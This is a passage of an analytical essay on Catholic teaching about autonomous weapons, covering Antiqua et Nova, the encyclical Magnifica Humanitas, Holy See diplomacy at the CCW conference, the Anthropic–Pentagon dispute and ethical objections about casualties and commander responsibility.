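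After the note appeared, the Holy See's diplomats used its reasoning to demand more. In September 2025, the Holy See Mission (2025) in New York argued, in words very close to paragraph 100, that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. Francis had inferred from this in 2023 that armies must ensure human oversight, and the dicasteries had used it to support a ban on use. The diplomats concluded that states should adopt an immediate moratorium on development or use, and a binding treaty to keep decisions over life and death under meaningful human control. Since the same premise has led to three different policies, it cannot by itself show which is right. Someone who prefers a moratorium to better oversight needs a further reason, such as that no government can check from outside whether a rival's drones are under human control.

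In October 2025, the Holy See Mission (2025) compared weapons without meaningful human control to anti-personnel landmines, which anyone can set off by accident. The comparison is good because a mine also kills without anyone choosing the victim, and most states have banned mines by treaty. But the diplomats made it while regretting that some states had just withdrawn from that treaty, which shows how fragile such bans can be. They also backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a binding prohibition of autonomous weapons by 2026. When they renewed their request for a moratorium in February 2026, the United States was moving the other way, with what Crux describes as a policy of rapid AI acceleration that includes developing autonomous weapons.

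The Holy See submitted a working paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, for the Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026. Catholic Culture lists one of its section titles as "The imperative of effective and self-aware human agency", which echoes Leo's paragraph 200. According to InfoVaticana, the diplomats started from the final report that a group of government experts had approved on 3 September, and argued that it was time to turn this accumulated knowledge into a concrete framework.

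The diplomats' main argument is that applying two rules of humanitarian law that govern every attack takes human virtues no machine can exercise or replace. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. This argument should be more useful in negotiations than paragraph 100, because governments that do not share the Church's view of the person have already accepted the rules. It is more convincing for proportionality than for distinction. Recognising a uniform is largely a matter of perception, and machines may come to do it better than soldiers. Proportionality requires judging how many civilian deaths a military gain such as the capture of a bridge would justify, which no sensor can measure.

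The ban Francis had asked for, cited in paragraph 100, covers use and does not distinguish between types of weapon. The diplomats asked for a moratorium that would cover development as well as use, but their permanent ban would exempt weapons that neither target people nor are likely to harm them by accident. They also revived their 2021 proposal for an international organisation to supervise AI.

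The conference ended without a treaty. States decided to keep drafting an instrument but did not settle whether it will be legally binding, so they have in effect missed the 2026 deadline that the Holy See had supported. If the instrument is voluntary, a government could endorse it and still deploy a drone that chooses whom to kill.

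## How have Catholic and secular readers responded?

In January 2025, news organisations emphasised different parts of *Antiqua et Nova*. Reuters' *Vatican says AI has 'shadow of evil,' calls for close oversight* (2025) opens with misinformation, while White's *Vatican warns against AI being controlled by powerful companies* leads with corporate power. eWeek's *Vatican Statement on AI Warns of “Instruments of War”* (2025) leads with war. Dyos (2025) gave the strongest version in Fortune's *The Catholic Church condemns the use of AI in war*. That headline goes further than the note, as did Aleteia's a year later.

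eWeek's summary is closer to the text but changes one argument. It traces the danger of an arms race to the removal of human moral judgement, whereas paragraph 99 traces it to the ease of waging war. The difference matters, because two armies that kept an officer in charge of every strike could still race each other to build cheaper drones. eWeek also quotes Bishop Paul Tighe, one of the note's four signatories, who said it was trying "to see the potential" of AI. In the war paragraphs, that appreciation amounts to half a sentence about AI's analytical abilities.

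Filipović gave a more detailed assessment in May 2025. He admires the note's account of the human person as spiritual, bodily and relational, but regrets that the dicasteries ignore the debate about global AI regulation, even in the section on warfare. His criticism is mostly right, though paragraph 100 does report Francis's call for a prohibition, which is a political demand. The dicasteries never mention the talks that states had been holding in Geneva for years, or say who would negotiate a ban and check that armies obeyed it. Vatican diplomats have had to supply those details themselves.

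Nicholas Sawicki, a member of the Catholic social-teaching association CAPP, was more enthusiastic. In *A Gift on Artificial Intelligence*, he praises the distinction between intelligence and computation and mentions warfare only in a list of practical challenges. Unnamed critics cited on the same page complain that the note lacks specific guidelines for developers and policymakers, and that it dwells on AI's harms at the expense of its benefits. The complaint about guidelines applies especially to war, because the note gives no test for "proper" human control. The critics' examples of neglected benefits are healthcare and education. The dicasteries also do not discuss a possible military benefit, which is that better weapons might kill fewer civilians.

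### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Charles Camosy, a theologian at The Catholic University of America, told the university in an interview for *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents* that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) in 2025. The department later wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

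Philip Kosloski, writing for Aleteia on 3 March 2026, compared paragraphs 99 and 100 of the note with Amodei's refusal to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons. A more reliable system could remove Amodei's objection but not the dicasteries', so the two are less alike than the comparison suggests. Supporters of Anthropic also cited the note to defend the company's restriction on surveillance. National Catholic Reporter's *By refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic holds moral line on AI* quotes the note's warning against surveillance that exploits people or restricts their freedom.

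On 16 March, fourteen scholars calling themselves the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a federal appeals court in Washington. They relied on the part of just war theory that governs conduct during a war, and did not cite *Antiqua et Nova*. They argued that before each violent act, a human being must judge whether the force is proportionate to the military goal and whether it respects the immunity of non-combatants. Because these judgements are "prudential—not mere pattern matching", they said, weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human oversight fail this requirement by definition. The scholars acknowledged that their position was stricter than Anthropic's, and said they would oppose such weapons even if they were "perfectly reliable".

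Two months later, Leo called just war theory outdated. This makes the scholars' choice of authority look awkward but does little to weaken their argument, because Leo still insists on protecting civilians and on proportionality.

Camosy, who organised the brief, goes further when speaking for himself. He doubts that "war" is the right word if a swarm of drones decides who in a group of people will live, since the Catholic tradition has always understood war as a human enterprise. This vividly expresses what is missing, but it would be risky to establish in law, because the rules that protect civilians in war would need another basis if the killing were not war.

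He also defends the company's right to limit what its customers do. He compares the company to a Catholic hospital that dispenses contraceptive pills for approved medical purposes but must refuse if the government demands that it prescribe them as birth control. Readers who reject the Church's teaching on contraception could think instead of a drug company that refuses to supply executioners. The principle fits Leo's later demand that those who design and train military systems answer for their decisions, since it would be strange to hold a company responsible for a use of its product that it had no right to refuse.

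The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that the military might be unable to depend on Claude, given the limits Anthropic had built into it and their contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk. A ruling against the government in a separate case was still in effect that day.

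The case concerned procurement law and constitutional rights, and the judges did not have to decide whether autonomous weapons are moral. But it showed that a company may now lose military customers for following Leo's advice in paragraph 198 of the encyclical, where he favours "allowing AI models to establish appropriate boundaries".

### Supporters and critics of the encyclical

Since May 2026, most commentators have discussed *Magnifica Humanitas* instead of the note. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations, quotes Francis's sentence about machines and killing but does not name *Antiqua et Nova*. It credits both popes with arguing that handing lethal decisions to algorithms shields politicians and commanders from the moral weight of what they do. It also counts 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. With that much support, the popes'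 position is not eccentric, but a majority could not produce a treaty in a forum that works by consensus.

Maryann Cusimano Love's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Arms Control Association, 2026) discusses the encyclical and mentions the note only as an earlier step in the Church's long conversation with scientists and AI companies. Love welcomes Leo's appeal to "disarm" AI. She reports that he compared this with the Church's work for nuclear disarmament when the encyclical was presented, because every great technical power needs moral discernment and public control. The comparison is less helpful as a guide to arms control, because inspectors can count missiles and warheads but can't tell by looking at a remotely piloted drone whether a software update has made it autonomous.

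In *Machines must never decide over life and death* (2026), a commentary published during the Geneva conference, Elmar Nass also backs the Vatican's appeal for a ban, arguing that a machine has neither conscience nor any understanding of human dignity. Those are essentially the dicasteries' premises in paragraphs 39 and 100, so his case faces the same objections as theirs.

Craig Albert, who teaches intelligence and security studies at Augusta University, finds the encyclical harder to accept. In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) says that as a Catholic he receives it with deep reverence, but he believes democratic societies can protect human dignity only if they are prepared to use AI responsibly in war. He therefore wants them to keep developing military AI, with much stronger guardrails, and does not think just war doctrine is necessarily outdated.

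Albert's position is closer to the note than to the encyclical. The dicasteries accept that governments may defend themselves, and they ask for the strictest ethical scrutiny of AI in armaments, which could take the form of guardrails. The conflict is over weapons that choose human targets. Albert and the dicasteries would have little left to disagree about if his guardrails guaranteed a human decision before every lethal strike, but his position would still conflict with paragraph 100 if they guaranteed only careful testing and a limited area of operation.

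Ukraine is the hardest case for anyone who wants military AI stopped. In his Council on Foreign Relations essay on the encyclical, David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, supports Leo and agrees that just war theory is outdated, but observes that few people would deny Ukraine the AI-assisted drones it uses to defend itself against Russia. This suggests that rejecting the theory does not answer its questions. Tobias Winright and four co-authors argue in The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026), also about the encyclical, that calling the theory outdated does not excuse anyone from asking when self-defence permits armed force. They are surely right, because a government deciding whether its case counts as self-defence "in the strictest sense" will have to ask how grave the attack is, what alternatives remain and how much harm its response will do, which are just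 war theory's own criteria.

### Might a machine spare more civilians than a soldier?

One objection to paragraph 100 starts from the fact that it does not mention casualty figures. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, and Vincent Müller, a philosopher, are among those associated with the argument that autonomous weapons might spare civilians whom soldiers would kill. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because he could die if he waits two more seconds. A machine can wait because it has no life to lose, and it does not get tired or seek revenge. Scheffer imagines a future weapon that distinguishes civilians from soldiers in the last seconds of its flight and corrects its course to hit only the military target.

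If soldiers kill 40 civilians in every hundred strikes and machines would kill 20, anyone who insists on using soldiers has to justify the 20 additional deaths.

Leo answers part of this in paragraph 198. He rejects talk of "artificial moral agents", as if machines could tell right from wrong more consistently than people. He says moral judgement is more than calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person, so it is not permissible to entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that the machine would be the better moral judge, but the objection does not depend on that claim. An airbag has no conscience and still saves lives, and a defender of autonomous weapons can say that the 20 survivors would not care how the machine reached its decision. Leo's argument is about who may decide, and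 it leaves open what people should do if obeying the rule leads to more deaths than breaking it.

Leo adds in the same paragraph that his objection does not diminish the importance of instilling values and sound judgement in AI systems as far as possible. A weapon could be designed with this in mind so that an officer chooses the target, but the weapon can call off the attack if its camera shows children nearby. This would save some of the 20 without letting a machine choose whom to kill. It would not cover all of Scheffer's example, because a weapon that steers away from civilians and towards a soldier does more than call off an attack.

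The Vatican gave an older reply in May 2014, when, as America Magazine recalls, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi told policymakers in Geneva that decisions over life and death call for human qualities such as compassion and insight. He admitted that people apply these qualities imperfectly in the heat of war, but said that they are "neither replaceable nor programmable". But fear and hatred are human qualities too, and the figure of 40 dead civilians already reflects their effects as well as those of compassion. Tomasi's point is stronger for people whom the figures leave out. A soldier may decline to kill an enemy he could lawfully shoot, perhaps because the man is unarmed and bathing in a river. Statistics on civilian deaths would never record that mercy, and nothing would lead a machine that followed the rules perfectly to spare him.

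The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists are the most consistent, since they reject even a perfectly reliable autonomous weapon. They contrast Anthropic's doubts about the reliability of its own technology with the confidence of Waymo, a self-driving car company that expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. The scholars could defend accepting a tenfold improvement on the road but not on the battlefield by arguing that a car that hits a pedestrian has failed at its task, while an autonomous weapon that kills a person has done what its makers intended, so only the weapon takes over a decision to kill. This is a real difference, but it doesn't give the families of the 20 a reason why the principle was worth their loss, and the brief doesn't discuss such losses.

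Another answer accepts that autonomous weapons should be judged by casualties but disputes how those casualties are counted. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a backgrounder on the encyclical from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), calls reducing the risk to soldiers a laudable goal but warns that war becomes easier to start when it seems less risky. If an army with machines carried out 250 strikes instead of 100, it would kill 50 civilians instead of 40, even though each strike killed half as many on average. The bishops offer no evidence that governments would behave this way, and the effect could be smaller than they fear. But anyone who defends autonomous weapons by their results also has to count the deaths from any additional strikes.

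### Has the commander already made the decision?

Another objection is that whoever launches an autonomous weapon has already made the moral decision, as in the case of the commander and the valley. The Pentagon's broad idea of human judgement also supports this view. Antiqua et Nova itself supplies a premise for the argument in paragraph 111, which quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine", and adds that only a human person can be morally responsible. If responsibility cannot move to the machine, the commander seems to have handed nothing over.

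Paragraph 46 of the note contains the beginnings of a reply. It states that a machine can make a technical choice between options, but only a person can decide. On that view, the commander has let a machine choose when a person should have decided. He remains responsible for the result, but being responsible for a death is different from deciding on it. A man who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is to blame if a child dies, but he never considered whether that child should die.

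If this reply condemns autonomous weapons because no one makes a decision about each victim, it also counts against much of modern warfare. Artillery crews shell positions they cannot see, and bomber pilots rarely know who is inside a building, so they do not consider their individual victims either. Leo partly accepts this, since he warns in paragraph 199 that any technology that makes it easier to attack without seeing people's faces lowers the moral threshold of conflict. The dicasteries criticize remote control in paragraph 99 of Antiqua et Nova, but they do not explain why only autonomous weapons deserve a ban.

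The fourteen scholars answer more precisely, because they tie human judgement to each use of force. Suppose a commander releases drones at six in the morning to destroy army trucks on a mountain road. At nine, the drones strike abandoned army trucks that villagers are using to flee the fighting. The commander could not have weighed the harm to the villagers at six, because nobody knew they would be there. His judgement about the road therefore did not include the judgement about proportionality that this strike required.

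Even so, every weapon takes some time to strike after the decision to use it. A cruise missile may fly for an hour, and few would deny that the officer who launched it made a moral decision. The scholars do not say how long a judgement stays valid or how large an area it can cover. One plausible test is whether the facts the commander relied on are likely to hold until the weapon strikes. An autonomous weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes might pass, but one that searches a city for a week would not. The scholars rule out the first case only because they define autonomous weapons as lacking meaningful human oversight, and a government would answer that its weapons do not fit that definition.

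There may also be no single moment at which the decision is made. Balthasar (2026), in *Why 'human control' over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, argues that real oversight must span a weapon's entire lifecycle, not just the moment of attack. This helps the objection by confirming that choices made long before a strike matter morally, but it undermines the idea that the commander has already decided everything. On the mountain road, an engineer chose the images from which the drones learned to recognise an army truck, an official accepted their error rate, and the commander picked the road and the hour. None of them decided that the villagers should die. Oversight at every stage might have prevented the strike, for instance by requiring the drones to check for civilians, but it would not by itself settle how to divide the blame afterwards.
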